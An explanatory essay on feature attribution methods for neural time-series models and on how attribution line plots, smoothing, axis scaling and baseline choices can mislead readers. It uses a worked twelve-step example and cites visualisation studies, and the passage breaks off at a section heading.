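# Line plots of attributions over time series: how they mislead, and how to show attribution evidence for sequential data

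## Attributions over time and the plots that show them

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage at a patient's chest, the vibration of an engine or a share price. Neural networks now classify and forecast time series in medicine, industry and finance, but it is hard to tell from a network's weights which measurements it relied on for a given answer. Attribution methods try to show this by giving every input value a number for its influence on one output of the model. These numbers are in time order too, so it is natural to plot them as a line against time, like the measurements themselves.

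That line is an attribution curve. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes giving each variable one score at each time step as still the dominant way to explain time series models. Each point on the curve is calculated, although the curve looks like a recording. Its value depends on the model, the attribution method and what the method compares the input with.

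### The series, the output and the attribution matrix

The input is x, and x[t,c] is the measurement at time step t in channel c. A time step is one position in the sequence, however much real time separates the positions. A channel is one variable in the series, such as one lead of an electrocardiogram (ECG). A model takes all of x and returns one or more outputs. Attributions are computed for a single output, f(x), and form a matrix with one number a[t,c] for each x[t,c]. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) uses this setup for classifiers, with f(x) as the probability of the predicted class. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) uses the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. Even a series with one channel and 500 steps has 500 attributions, as *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time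 Series Classification* (Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues, 2023) points out, and a twelve-lead ECG of the same length has 6,000.

The choice of output can change the sign of every attribution. A classifier with two classes returns two probabilities that sum to one, so whatever raises the first lowers the second by the same amount. With any of the four methods below, the attribution curve for the second class is therefore the mirror image of the curve for the first, even though both explain the same prediction. Unless the caption names the class, the reader can't tell which of the two curves is shown.

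A single curve shows one number per time step, so plotting attributions for several channels also means picking one channel or combining them. Adding the channels up can hide attributions, because 0.3 on one ECG lead and −0.3 on another at the same time step sum to zero, and the plot shows neither.

### Four ways to produce the numbers

Gradient times input is the cheapest. The gradient of the output with respect to x[t,c] is the slope: how fast f changes if that one measurement moves a little. The method multiplies slope by measurement:

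a[t,c] = x[t,c] · ∂f/∂x[t,c]

Multiplying each slope by its input changes what the attribution measures. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, for a person with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra dollar in the second investment would add more to the predicted capital. The products, $105,000 and $10,000, show that most of the predicted capital comes from the first.

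A gradient describes the model only near the input, so it can mislead badly where the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Increasing x, the only input, from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to about 0.993, but gradient times input at x = 1 is only 0.034.

Integrated gradients deals with this by collecting slopes along a route. The user picks a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For time series it is usually all zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the slope on the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

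a[t,c] = (x[t,c] − x′[t,c]) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x[t,c] dα

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and proved that these numbers sum to f(x) − f(x′). Let g(α) be the model's output a fraction α of the way along the line, so that g goes from f(x′) to f(x). At each point, the rate of change of g is the sum, over all inputs, of the slope for that input times that input's total change from x′ to x. Integrating this rate over the whole line gives the total change in output, and each input's share of the integral is its attribution. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 points on the line.

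Occlusion needs no slopes. It replaces one measurement with a baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop:

a[t,c] = f(x) − f(x with x[t,c] set to the baseline)

If removing the measurement raises the output, the attribution is negative. For time series, Ismail and colleagues also use occlusion to blank out groups of values, within one time step or across several.

SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts with every measurement unknown, when the best available prediction is the model's average output. It then reveals the measurements one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each. This change depends on which measurements are already known, so SHAP averages each measurement's change over every possible order. The resulting attributions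 sum to f(x) minus the average output, which serves here as the baseline output.

An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the inputs, which means 4,096 subsets for twelve time steps and far too many to compute for 500, so software samples them instead. Some versions for time series also treat a window of neighbouring steps as one unit. García-García and Hidalgo (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, say that these versions reduce both the amount of computation and the splitting of credit across adjacent steps. Most models cannot run with gaps in the input, so the values treated as unknown have to be filled in. They can be drawn independently of the known values or drawn to fit them. The two methods give the same SHAP values only if the inputs are independent of each other, as Sarpong and Commey note, and neighbouring measurements in a time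 series seldom are.

Two properties of these methods matter for plotting. Attributions are signed if a plus or minus shows whether the measurement raised or lowered the output, and additive if the method guarantees that they sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. A toy model with two time steps illustrates additivity. Its output is the product of the two measurements, both measurements equal 1, and the baseline is zero for both, so the output difference to explain is 1. Sarpong and Commey work this case out for integrated gradients and SHAP, and the results for the other two methods follow from those methods' formulas.

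| Method | Signed | Additive | Attributions in the toy model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | yes | only for linear models | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | yes | not in general | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| SHAP | yes | yes | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

Removing either measurement reduces the output to zero, so occlusion correctly gives each one a score equal to the whole output, but these scores can't be read as shares of a total.

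Additivity does not determine the attributions uniquely either. Moving the baseline in the toy model from (0, 0) to (1, 0) gives integrated gradients attributions of 0 and 1, since only the second measurement now differs from the baseline. Two additive methods can also disagree on the same baseline. For a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with baseline zero and inputs 1 and 3, Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while SHAP's averaging over orders splits it evenly. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all agree when the model is linear, but these methods are hardly needed for linear models.

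Many attribution methods discard the sign. The classic saliency map takes the absolute value of the gradient, and Ancona and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it cannot separate evidence for an output from evidence against it. Jang and colleagues list eight methods for time series, published between 2017 and 2024, that return only magnitudes. They see this as a drawback, since users typically want to find the points that support a prediction.

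### A running example

Suppose a classifier reads twelve measurements from a single channel and returns a probability of 0.80 for some class. For the baseline input it returns 0.20. An additive, signed method produces these attributions:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

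The attributions sum to 0.60, the difference between the two outputs. They don't account for the first 0.20, which is the output for the baseline.

Steps 5 to 7 have the largest attributions, at 0.40, −0.35 and 0.38, for a net 0.43. The positive attributions in the whole series add up to 0.98 and the negative ones to −0.38, for a total of 0.60. Percentages of this total are misleading because positive and negative values partly cancel. Step 5 amounts to 67% of the total and step 7 to 63%, or 130% together. Without signs, the three steps would read 0.40, 0.35 and 0.38 and seem to have had similar effects, although the measurement at step 6 pulled the output down.

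### The displays, and what a reader can get from each

Seven kinds of display are in use for numbers like these:

- A separate curve plots attribution against time in a panel of its own, usually near a plot of the signal.
- A coloured line keeps the ordinary line plot of the signal and colours each stretch of it by attribution.
- A coloured background leaves the signal's line alone and puts a strip of colour behind each time step.
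- A grid drops the signal and shows one coloured cell per time step, with a row for each channel.
- Bars rise or fall from a zero line by the amount of the attribution.
- A many-sample display stacks many inputs on top of each other, one row of coloured pixels per sample.
- A projection reduces the whole attribution vector of each sample to one point in a scatter plot.

The first five displays show when the influential measurements were taken in one sample, provided the bars are in time order, and the many-sample display shows this for hundreds of samples. A projection has no time axis, so the reader has to open individual points to find out.

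A step's influence is easiest to read from a curve or bars, because both plot the value on an axis. In the running example, a reader can see that step 5 (0.40) is slightly above step 7 (0.38) if the plot has a decent scale. With colour, the reader has to match two nearly identical shades to a key.

A plot can show whether an input pushes the output up or down only if the attribution method keeps the sign. Signed attributions need a visible zero line when drawn as curves or bars, and a colour scale with a neutral middle when drawn as heatmaps, which show attribution as colour. Ancona and colleagues describe the usual heatmap convention, in which red marks inputs that push the output up and blue marks inputs that hold it down.

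The twelve attributions above describe one prediction, so no plot of them can show whether steps 5 to 7 matter for other inputs. The last two displays show how common a pattern is across samples. Schlegel and Keim (2024), in *Interactive dense pixel visualizations for time series and model attribution explanations*, put one sample on each row, start with a hundred rows, and sort them so that similar samples lie together and shared patterns appear as blocks. Schlegel and colleagues instead project the attributions of a whole dataset into scatter plots, in which clusters of points suggest groups of samples that the model treats alike.

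### The 2021 review

Discussion of these displays as a subject in its own right more or less starts with a short review, *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2021), which gathers ten published designs. Seven are kinds of heatmap: coloured circles at the time steps of an ECG, a line that turns red where attribution is high, two grids without the signal, and three coloured backgrounds. Two more build on the line plot. TSInsight draws the attributions as a second line plot, and timeXplain wraps the signal in a band whose width and colour follow the attribution. The tenth, MTSeer, draws SHAP values as bars above and below the line of a forecast. The review gives no search terms or inclusion rules, so it is a poor guide to how widespread each design was. It barely covers many-sample displays and projections of attributions, though Schlegel and Keim's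 group later built its own.

Schlegel and Keim's overall judgement is unfavourable. Heatmaps work on photographs, where the colour overlays something the viewer already recognises. On time series they are "rather hard to interpret even for experts". Schlegel and Keim call for more abstract displays that start with counterfactuals (slightly changed inputs that receive a different prediction), but say little about what an abstract display of attributions would look like. In one sentence of their conclusion, they recommend both enhanced line plots and a move away from heatmaps and line plots.

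Schlegel and Keim ran no user study, so their claim about experts is probably best taken as the informed opinion of two people who design such displays. To support it, they cite a 2019 paper from their own group, which they describe elsewhere in the review as a perturbation test, a check that alters highly attributed inputs and measures the change in the output. Such a test can rank attribution methods, but it involves no readers. They also cite a user study by Jeyakumar and colleagues, in which explanations by example did better than heatmaps for time series. That study compared two kinds of explanation, and it doesn't show whether people had trouble with the colours, the attributions or the signals themselves.

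"Hard to interpret" also covers two different problems, and the review usefully mentions both. Some of the difficulty comes from the drawing, as when colour makes the signal's own line hard to see, and the rest comes from the numbers. Attribution methods often put a high value right next to a negligible one, as at steps 4 and 5 of the running example, which confuses people who expect a model to respond to longer-lasting shapes. A better drawing will show this pattern more clearly but won't make it easier to interpret. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* places the fault in the format of one score per value. On this view, a temporal model works with relations, such as how a value at one time affects other variables later, and a matrix a[t,c] has no cell for a relation. If that is right, the objection applies equally to all seven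 displays.

Heatmaps are still in use despite this criticism, even in Konstanz. The system that Schlegel and colleagues published in 2023 still shows single samples as a line plot over a coloured background, but adds counterfactuals and tools for editing the series. In 2021, Schlegel and Keim criticised the separate curve only mildly. They grant that TSInsight's second line plot allows a closer look at the attributions, and object only that readers struggle to find the matching time step in the signal. They do not address what the line between two attributions represents.

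## What a connecting line adds to the values

An attribution method returns one number per time step and nothing for the time in between. Plotting software joins the numbers with straight segments, which add slopes, crossings and areas that the numbers don't have. Smoothing, the choice of axes and the width of the panel also change the curve's shape. A reader can't tell from the plot alone whether a bump in the curve comes from the model or from one of these choices.

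### Between the time steps

In the running example, the attribution is 0.40 at step 5 and −0.35 at step 6, so the line between them crosses zero at about 5.53. The model had no input at 5.53, because nobody took a measurement then, but someone who treats the line as a recording might conclude that the input stopped mattering at that moment or that its influence changed direction. Similarly, the line from step 4 to step 5 passes through 0.20 at 4.5, as if influence had been building up, although the model had no input there either.

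Some plotting tools draw a smooth curve through the points instead of straight segments. Such a curve usually overshoots, so it peaks slightly to one side of step 5 and slightly above 0.40, at a value the attribution method never produced.

An attribution has no value between time steps for a connecting line to estimate. Temperature is different, because the air had some temperature between two readings and a straight line is a fair guess at it. To get an attribution for step 5.5, someone would have to record the signal more finely and build a model that takes the extra measurement as input, and that model's attributions at steps 5 and 6 would probably be different.

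Unbroken lines also look more credible than broken ones, as Song and Szafir (2018) found in *Where's My Data?*, a study of time series charts with missing values. They recruited 66 people online to judge which of two half-hours had the higher average, and 80 for a second experiment to judge which had the steeper trend. They filled the gaps with zeros, with the mean of the remaining data, or with points on a straight line between the neighbours, and they varied the drawing, with some versions breaking the line at the gap. People rated the straight-line filling as the most credible, at 4.88 in the first experiment and 4.90 in the second, against 4.45 and 4.49 for zeros. Broken lines lowered the ratings, but the style of drawing had no significant effect on accuracy in either experiment.

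These charts showed measured quantities with some readings missing, unlike a complete set of attributions. Still, readers probably give a continuous attribution curve some of the same unwarranted trust. Adding a dot at each time step is an easy remedy, since it distinguishes the values from the line between them. It stops working at around 500 steps, when the dots run together.

### Smoothing moves the peaks

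Raw attributions are often jagged, and a moving average makes them look more like a signal. A centred three-step average replaces each value with the mean of that value and its two neighbours. The table gives the results of this average and two other common filters for the middle of the running example.

| Time step | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
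| Three-step mean | 0.007 | 0.143 | 0.017 | 0.143 | 0.027 | 0.137 | 0.013 |
| Five-step mean | 0.088 | 0.014 | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Three-step median | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

After three-step averaging, the curve peaks at steps 4, 6 and 8 and dips at steps 5 and 7, the two steps that did the most to raise the output. Step 4, which had an attribution of exactly zero, is now tied for the highest peak with step 6, which lowered the output. This happens because the window around step 4 includes the 0.40 at step 5 but not the −0.35 at step 6, while the window around step 5 includes both.

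A wider window doesn't fix this. A five-step window moves the outer peaks to steps 3 and 9 and merges steps 5 to 7 into one low hump. A trailing average, which uses the current step and the two before it, gives the same numbers as the centred one but plots each a step later, so its peaks fall at steps 5, 7 and 9. Two of the three are on the right steps, but only by coincidence. The median, a standard choice for spiky data because it ignores lone outliers, does worst. It leaves a single tall peak of 0.38 at step 6, where the true value is −0.35.

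The averages are useful for measuring how much a three-step window contributed. Three times the 0.143 at step 6 is 0.43, the net attribution of steps 5 to 7. But if the axis is still labeled "attribution", readers may mistakenly look for the cause of the peak in the measurement at step 6 alone.

People read smoothed lines differently from bars of raw values. In *The Effect of Smoothing on the Interpretation of Time Series Data*, Stein, Jacobson and Chevalier (2023) asked 999 people about plots of daily COVID-19 cases. Each person saw ten plots, covering between 30 and 360 days, with the daily counts as bars, a line showing the average of the last seven days, or both. The share of trials in which participants reported an upward or downward trend was 9 percentage points higher when the line was present, and the share in which they reported a recurring pattern was 23 points higher when the bars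 were present. The lines were always smoothed and the bars never were, so the results can't separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of drawing a line.

Participants also drew how they thought the cases would continue. In one plot the cases rose throughout, but the smoothed line had a sharp kink at the end. People who saw only the bars expected the rise to go on. Many of those who saw the line took the kink for the top of a peak and drew a fall.

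Averaging COVID-19 counts over seven days made sense because many authorities reported few cases at weekends, and the seven-day window removed the weekly cycle this created. There is rarely such a reason to smooth attributions. A positive attribution next to a negative one may be noise, but it can also come from a model that responds to sudden changes, which it may do by subtracting one measurement from the next. In that case, smoothing removes evidence of how the model uses the data.

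### Area and sampling rate

Filling the area under a line encourages readers to judge influence by area, and even without the fill, a broad hump tends to look like more influence than a narrow spike. Suppose a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure at hours 0, 1, 2 and 12, and each reading gets an attribution of 0.1. Plotted against clock time, the line is level and the area under it is 1.2, of which 1.0 (83%) lies between hours 2 and 12, when nobody took a reading. The reading at hour 12 accounts for only a quarter of the total attribution, the same as each of the others. Plotting against step number reduces the gap's share of the area to a third, but hides the fact that ten hours passed.

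Even with evenly spaced steps, the net area under the line differs from the sum of the attributions, because the first and last values get only half their weight. In the running example, the area is 0.545 and the sum is 0.60. A neighbour of opposite sign also reduces the area a spike covers. A lone spike of 0.40 covers an area of 0.40, but the spike at step 5 covers only about 0.31 because the line falls to −0.35 on its right.

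The curve's height can also mislead, because it depends on how often the sensor records. If a new device takes two measurements for every old one, and each pair splits the old step's attribution equally, the 0.40 at step 5 becomes two values of 0.20 and the −0.35 becomes two of −0.175. The total is still 0.60, but the whole curve is half as high, so anyone who compares the two plots will think the second model relied less on that stretch of the signal.

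Attributions halve exactly only if the method is additive and the model treats the two measurements alike. If the model takes the maximum of two identical measurements, occlusion gives both an attribution of zero, because blanking out either one leaves the output unchanged.

Dividing each attribution by the time it covers makes curves at different sampling rates comparable. A value of 0.20 for half a step is then 0.40 per step, as before. For irregular data, the analyst has to decide how much time each reading represents. The blood pressure reading at hour 12 could reasonably represent ten hours or one minute. That choice sets the height of the curve, so the caption should state it.

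### The vertical axis

Most plotting software scales the vertical axis to fit the smallest and largest values. If every attribution in the running example were a hundred times smaller, the largest would be 0.004 and the output would move only from 0.200 to 0.206. The curve would look exactly the same except for the tick labels, which small plots in papers often omit.

Automatic scaling can also leave zero off the vertical axis. If all the attributions lie between 0.08 and 0.12, the curve fills the panel's full height and some steps seem to have no influence, although every step pushed the output up by a similar amount.

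Fixing the axis across samples solves both problems but creates another. One sample with a very large attribution flattens the curves for the rest, and a curve that looks flat may still contain everything the model used for a close decision. Within a single curve, too, a scale that fits 0.40 leaves the 0.09 at step 12 barely above the zero line, even though it is the third-largest positive value. No single scale suits every purpose, but printing the two outputs next to the plot, here 0.80 for the input and 0.20 for the baseline, lets the reader see how big a difference the attributions divide among the time steps.

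### A panel under the signal

A separate attribution panel, as in TSInsight, can use its full height for the attributions, which makes small differences between steps easier to read. But to relate an attribution to the signal, the reader has to find the same horizontal position in the other panel.

This is easy with twelve steps. An ECG that records 500 values per second for ten seconds has 5,000 steps, so each pixel in a panel 1,000 pixels wide covers five of them. If the reader's eye drifts sideways by five pixels, it lands 25 steps away. That is 50 milliseconds, about half the length of the main spike in a heartbeat, and the reader may then misidentify which part of the beat the model used.

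Schlegel and Keim suggest that this design can still help experts who know when an event such as an anomaly happened. That seems right, because they only have to read the attribution at that time. People who start from a peak and search for its cause have a harder task. Vertical guide lines through both panels help, as does a cursor that marks the same step in each.

Plotting both lines in one panel with two vertical axes saves the reader from looking back and forth between panels. But the two quantities have different units, so where the lines cross depends on how the software scales the axes.

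*Graphical Perception of Multiple Time Series* (Javed, McDonnel and Elmqvist, 2010) compared shared and separate panels in an experiment with 16 engineering students. Participants viewed two, four or eight series and looked for the series with the highest value at one moment, the series that rose most over the whole period, and differences between values at separate times. Shared panels were typically more efficient for comparisons within a short stretch of time. Separate panels generally did better when the comparison spanned the whole width, where overlapping lines in a shared panel got in the way. All the series had positive values on the same scale, and no task required tracing a peak in one series to its cause in another. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the drawback that Schlegel and Keim describe, but it is useful for a related problem.

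### Too many lines, or too many steps

That problem is how to show several channels. A twelve-lead ECG produces twelve attribution curves, and in a shared panel they stay near zero for most of the recording and spike at the same heartbeats. They therefore overlap most at the points the reader most wants to see, and whichever curve the software draws last covers the others. Schlegel and Keim saw the same overlap in an ECG display that used coloured circles, where later points hid earlier ones.

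The results of Javed and colleagues suggest that a shared panel suits finding which lead mattered most at one beat, and separate panels suit comparisons across the recording. But twelve panels must share the available height, and participants in that study became less accurate as the panels got shorter. Javed and colleagues also insist on the same axis scaling in every panel. If each panel is scaled automatically, a lead that hardly affected the output gets a curve as tall as that of the lead that determined it.

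A single channel can also overplot itself if it has more steps than the panel has columns of pixels. The software then draws several values in the same column, and they merge into a vertical stroke. *How to Simplify a Line Chart* (Proma and Rosen, 2026) describes a method called M4 that takes advantage of this by keeping only four values for each column (the first, last, smallest and largest). The resulting picture is identical to the full plot.

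A dense line plot also shows nothing about the values it discards. If a pixel column covers 50 time steps and begins and ends with zeros, a single attribution of 0.4 in the middle produces the same stroke as twenty of them, although the single attribution contributes 0.4 to the output and the twenty contribute 8 in total.

### Lines look like trends

Even a line joining just two points affects how people describe data. Zacks and Tversky, in *Bars and Lines* (1999), gave each of 69 students a graph of two values, A and B, without saying what they were. Some saw two bars and others saw a line, and each student wrote one sentence describing the graph. Every student who saw a line described a trend, such as Y decreasing as X increases. All but five of those who saw bars compared two separate values.

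In a second experiment, with 106 students, the graphs showed height either by age or by sex. There is no trend from female to male, but 3 of the 25 students who saw height by sex plotted as a line described one. One of them wrote, "The more male a person is, the taller he/she is". The type of graph affected the descriptions about twice as strongly as the choice of age or sex did.

Time steps have an order, so reading a trend into an attribution curve is less of a mistake than reading one into a line graph comparing men and women. But readers can still mistake what is changing. A line that climbs from 0.00 at step 4 to 0.40 at step 5 suggests that something grew, when the values show only that the measurement at step 4 had no effect on the prediction and the one at step 5 had a large effect.

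Real attribution curves have hundreds of points and a lot of jitter. The most detailed evidence on lines like these comes from *Visual Stenography* (Proma, Correll and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 20 engineering students with research experience in visualisation redrew charts. Each student saw nine real series, including a share price, a brain recording and monthly homicides in Chicago, at one of five levels of added noise. They copied each chart on a tablet in a single stroke, with the original in view, and were told to emphasise whatever they found significant. The charts had no axes, and their vertical range ran from the smallest value to the largest, much like an attribution curve with automatic scaling and no tick labels.

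Of the 180 sketches, 115 (64%) kept all the main features, including the noise. Another 29 (16%) left out only the noise. In 33 (18%), the sketch showed the overall trend but left out peaks, valleys and cycles, and this became more common as the noise increased. Between the cleanest and the noisiest charts, errors in the peaks and valleys grew by 44% to 85% in four of the seven series with prominent peaks, and shrank by 3% to 24% in the other three.

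Proma and colleagues concluded that people in this study mostly drew prominent peaks faithfully, though in noisy charts they drew peaks less reliably than trends. Proma and Rosen later made the stronger claim that these viewers "often ignored" peaks and valleys in noisy charts. Even the original finding is a problem for attribution curves, because the trend, which people preserve best, often means little, while the isolated peaks they sometimes drop may be the whole explanation. Proma and colleagues also counted peaks as faithful even when participants had moved them sideways, but in an attribution curve a peak in the wrong place points to the wrong measurement.

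Readers disagree about irregular lines in particular. In *How Does Title Framing Influence Pattern Identification in Line Charts?*, Lim, Pandey and colleagues (2026) showed 42 people 50 line charts from two American newspapers, for up to 15 seconds each, and asked them to pick one of seven patterns. People mostly agreed on lines with a single dominant feature. For the 12 charts the researchers had classed as irregular, participants often spread their choices over upward, downward, peak and valley, even though "irregular" was an option.

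Answers also varied with the chart's title, and a majority agreed on the intended pattern for nine of the ten charts with the longest titles. Each chart kept its own published title, so Lim and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the words from that of the line. But it is wise to assume that a caption such as "the model focuses on the second beat" supplies part of the interpretation that readers attribute to the curve.

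### Simplifying a crowded curve

The crudest way to simplify a crowded or noisy line before plotting is to keep every second point. In the running example, keeping only the odd steps gives a broad positive plateau, with 0.40 at step 5 joined directly to 0.38 at step 7, while keeping only the even steps gives one deep dip to −0.35. The odd steps sum to 0.81 and the even steps to −0.21, so a reader would draw opposite conclusions about the same prediction from the two plots.

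Proma and Rosen compared 19 better methods, from moving averages to algorithms that pick out a few important points. They ran each at 100 strengths on 80 real series and computed how well it preserved 12 features, including trends, cycles, local peaks and spikes. They scored each result by standardising its visual complexity and how well it preserved a feature, then subtracting the first from the second. The study had no human participants, and none of the series contained attributions.

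Gaussian smoothing, a moving average in which close neighbours count for more, most often earned an A on each of their 21 measures, including those for peaks. This is compatible with what averaging did to steps 5 and 7, because the grades are relative. An A means that Gaussian smoothing kept more than most of the alternatives for the complexity it left, but it may still have lost a lot. The measures for peaks also compare only prominence before and after smoothing, not position, so they are unaffected when a peak moves from step 5 to step 4 at full height.

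The result on spikes and local peaks is more useful here, because even methods that were consistent across series for most features were less predictable for these. Most methods got an A for preserving spikes on a series of daily high temperatures with clear spikes, but none did on a mostly smooth unemployment series. So a filter that has worked well on ECG signals may not work on the attributions for those signals, which can have a very different shape. The only safe check is to lay the simplified curve over the raw values and see whether the largest values are still in place.

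### The case for the line

The line still has strengths, and the first is precision. In a handbook on graph design, Few (2012) names length and position as the only two visual attributes that people can read accurately as quantities. A line plot shows values by position, while a heatmap shows them by colour.

A line also makes the order of the points easy to follow. With hundreds of unconnected dots that jump between positive and negative, readers lose track of which comes next. If the attributions have a trend, a line shows it well. For example, if a forecasting model relies heavily on the latest measurements and less and less on older ones, readers would probably see that at once. In the sketching study, people's errors in drawing trends stayed level or fell in most of the series as the noise increased.

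The best argument for connecting the points is that neighbouring time steps are often related, as Schlegel and Keim note, much as nearby pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. A patient's heart rate at one second is close to the rate at the next, but the attributions for those two seconds need not be related. Schlegel and colleagues report that in most cases attribution methods pick out only single time points as the most important, even for models that have learned patterns in time.

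You can test which situation applies by computing the correlation between each attribution and the next. If it is close to 1, neighbouring values are similar and the segments between them do little harm. In the running example the correlation is about −0.69, mostly because of the swings between steps 5, 6 and 7, where each segment joins two very different values.

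## Why a peak need not mark what the model used

Plotting the running example as twelve separate dots would remove every distortion caused by the connecting line. The peak at step 5 could still mislead because of how the attribution method computes its value. A heatmap with one colour per time step has the same problem, since it shows the same values.

### Curves that copy the signal

Take a model that adds up its inputs with equal weights:

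f(x) = w · (x[1] + x[2] + … + x[T])

The slope for every time step is w, so gradient times input gives a[t] = w · x[t], which is the signal multiplied by a constant. If w is positive and the software scales both axes automatically, the attribution curve has the same shape as the signal, whatever the model predicts. A reader who sees the two peaks line up will probably conclude that the model gives that event extra weight, although it weights every step equally. A plot of the plain gradient would be a flat line at w.

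The attributions are arithmetically correct. With inputs of 2, 4 and 6 and a weight of 0.1 on each, the third measurement contributes 0.6 to the output of 1.2. The attributions show how much each measurement added, but they don't show that the model responds to step 3 in any special way.

Real networks have unequal weights, but the signal can still dominate the product. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave the first clear evidence of this, from image classifiers, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and recomputed the attributions for a photograph of a bird. The bird's shape was still recognisable in the gradient times input and integrated gradients maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised. They also trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which left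 no real relationship to learn, and the digits still stood out in both kinds of map.

When Adebayo and colleagues ranked the attributions by absolute size, the order stayed similar after randomisation, but when they included the signs, the correlation with the original order fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. An unsigned curve is therefore more likely to hide the problem. The effect was strongest for the digits, whose background is exactly zero. The closest equivalent among time series is probably a signal that stays at zero between events, such as rainfall.

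*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) adapts the randomisation test to time series because attributions sometimes stay the same while the model's accuracy drops. *ShapeX* (2025) reports signs that other explanation methods for time series tend to mark outliers as key features, which would happen if the attributions copied the input.

Changing the units can also change the curve. Suppose the inputs 2, 4 and 6 are temperatures in degrees Celsius, and the model is rewritten to accept kelvin. The new model subtracts a constant, so its outputs and slopes stay the same, but the attributions go from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to about 27.5, 27.7 and 27.9. On an axis that starts at zero, the three steps look equally important. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found the same effect in image classifiers, where adding a constant to the inputs changed the gradient-times-input maps.

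Multiplying the gradient by the input can also hide the moments when a model is most sensitive. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solution moves chaotically between two lobes. Near the centre, a small change in x or y decides which lobe comes next, and the network's gradients are large. But x and y are close to zero there, so gradient times input gives them very little attribution. Higgs and colleagues accept such low values where zero stands for the average state, since an average measurement can't explain a departure from the average, but a reader looking for the decisive moment would still miss it.

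### The baseline decides what counts as influence

Gradient times input has a built-in baseline of zero. With integrated gradients, each attribution for the linear model is the weight times the difference between the input and the chosen baseline. The table shows the same model and the same three inputs with three baselines.

| Baseline | Step 1 (input 2) | Step 2 (input 4) | Step 3 (input 6) | Sum |
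|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |

With a baseline of 4, the second measurement seems to have no influence. With a baseline of 6, the third seems to have none, and an unsigned curve would peak at step 1, the opposite end from its earlier peak. All three rows are correct, because each explains the difference from its own baseline.

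Sarpong and Commey call the usual baseline of zero "often pathological" because it doesn't separate measurements that influence the model from those that merely differ from zero. The meaning of zero also depends on preprocessing, since zero becomes the average if an analyst standardises the data first. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, but many baselines can meet that condition. For weather forecasts, Higgs and colleagues suggest using the average for the time of year, a reference forecast, or another run from the same set of forecasts. The first would suit someone asking why tomorrow will be warmer than usual, and the last would suit someone asking why two runs disagree.

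In a real network, a new baseline can change the kind of pattern that appears. Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, studied networks that detect damage in a beam holding a wing section in a wind tunnel. Each sample covers 1.5 seconds, with 37 pressure sensors and 150 time steps. The networks choose among six conditions, five of them crack lengths from zero to half the beam's width. For one sample, Franz and colleagues computed integrated gradients with three baselines:

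- All zeros.
- The sample without each sensor's average level, so that only the fluctuations remain.
- Each sensor's average level, without the fluctuations.

With the first two, sensors near the wing's front edge had distinct bursts of high attribution, which Franz and colleagues took as a sign that the network responded to recurring shapes in the signal. With the third, the attributions were much smaller and scattered over single time steps.

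They then tested the networks on the baselines (the average levels) alone. Accuracy was about 50% for this network and 62% for a second one, trained with the wing at a steeper angle. When they removed the baselines, accuracy fell to one in six, the same as guessing. New networks trained on the baselines alone reached 86.5% and 83.7%, while networks trained on the fluctuations reached 47.4% and 34.8%. The researchers concluded that the original networks relied mainly on the baselines and that timing was secondary.

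The bursts were therefore a poor guide to what the model used, and the second baseline helps explain why. For any one sensor, the sample differs from that baseline by the same amount at all 150 steps, so the bursts come entirely from variation in the averaged slope. A sensor's level belongs to the whole window, but integrated gradients has to split the credit for it among single steps, and it did so unevenly. The accuracy tests have weaknesses too. A sample without its levels is unlike anything in the training data, which may account for part of the collapse in accuracy, and the new networks show only what information the data contain.

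### A rhythm becomes a row of bumps

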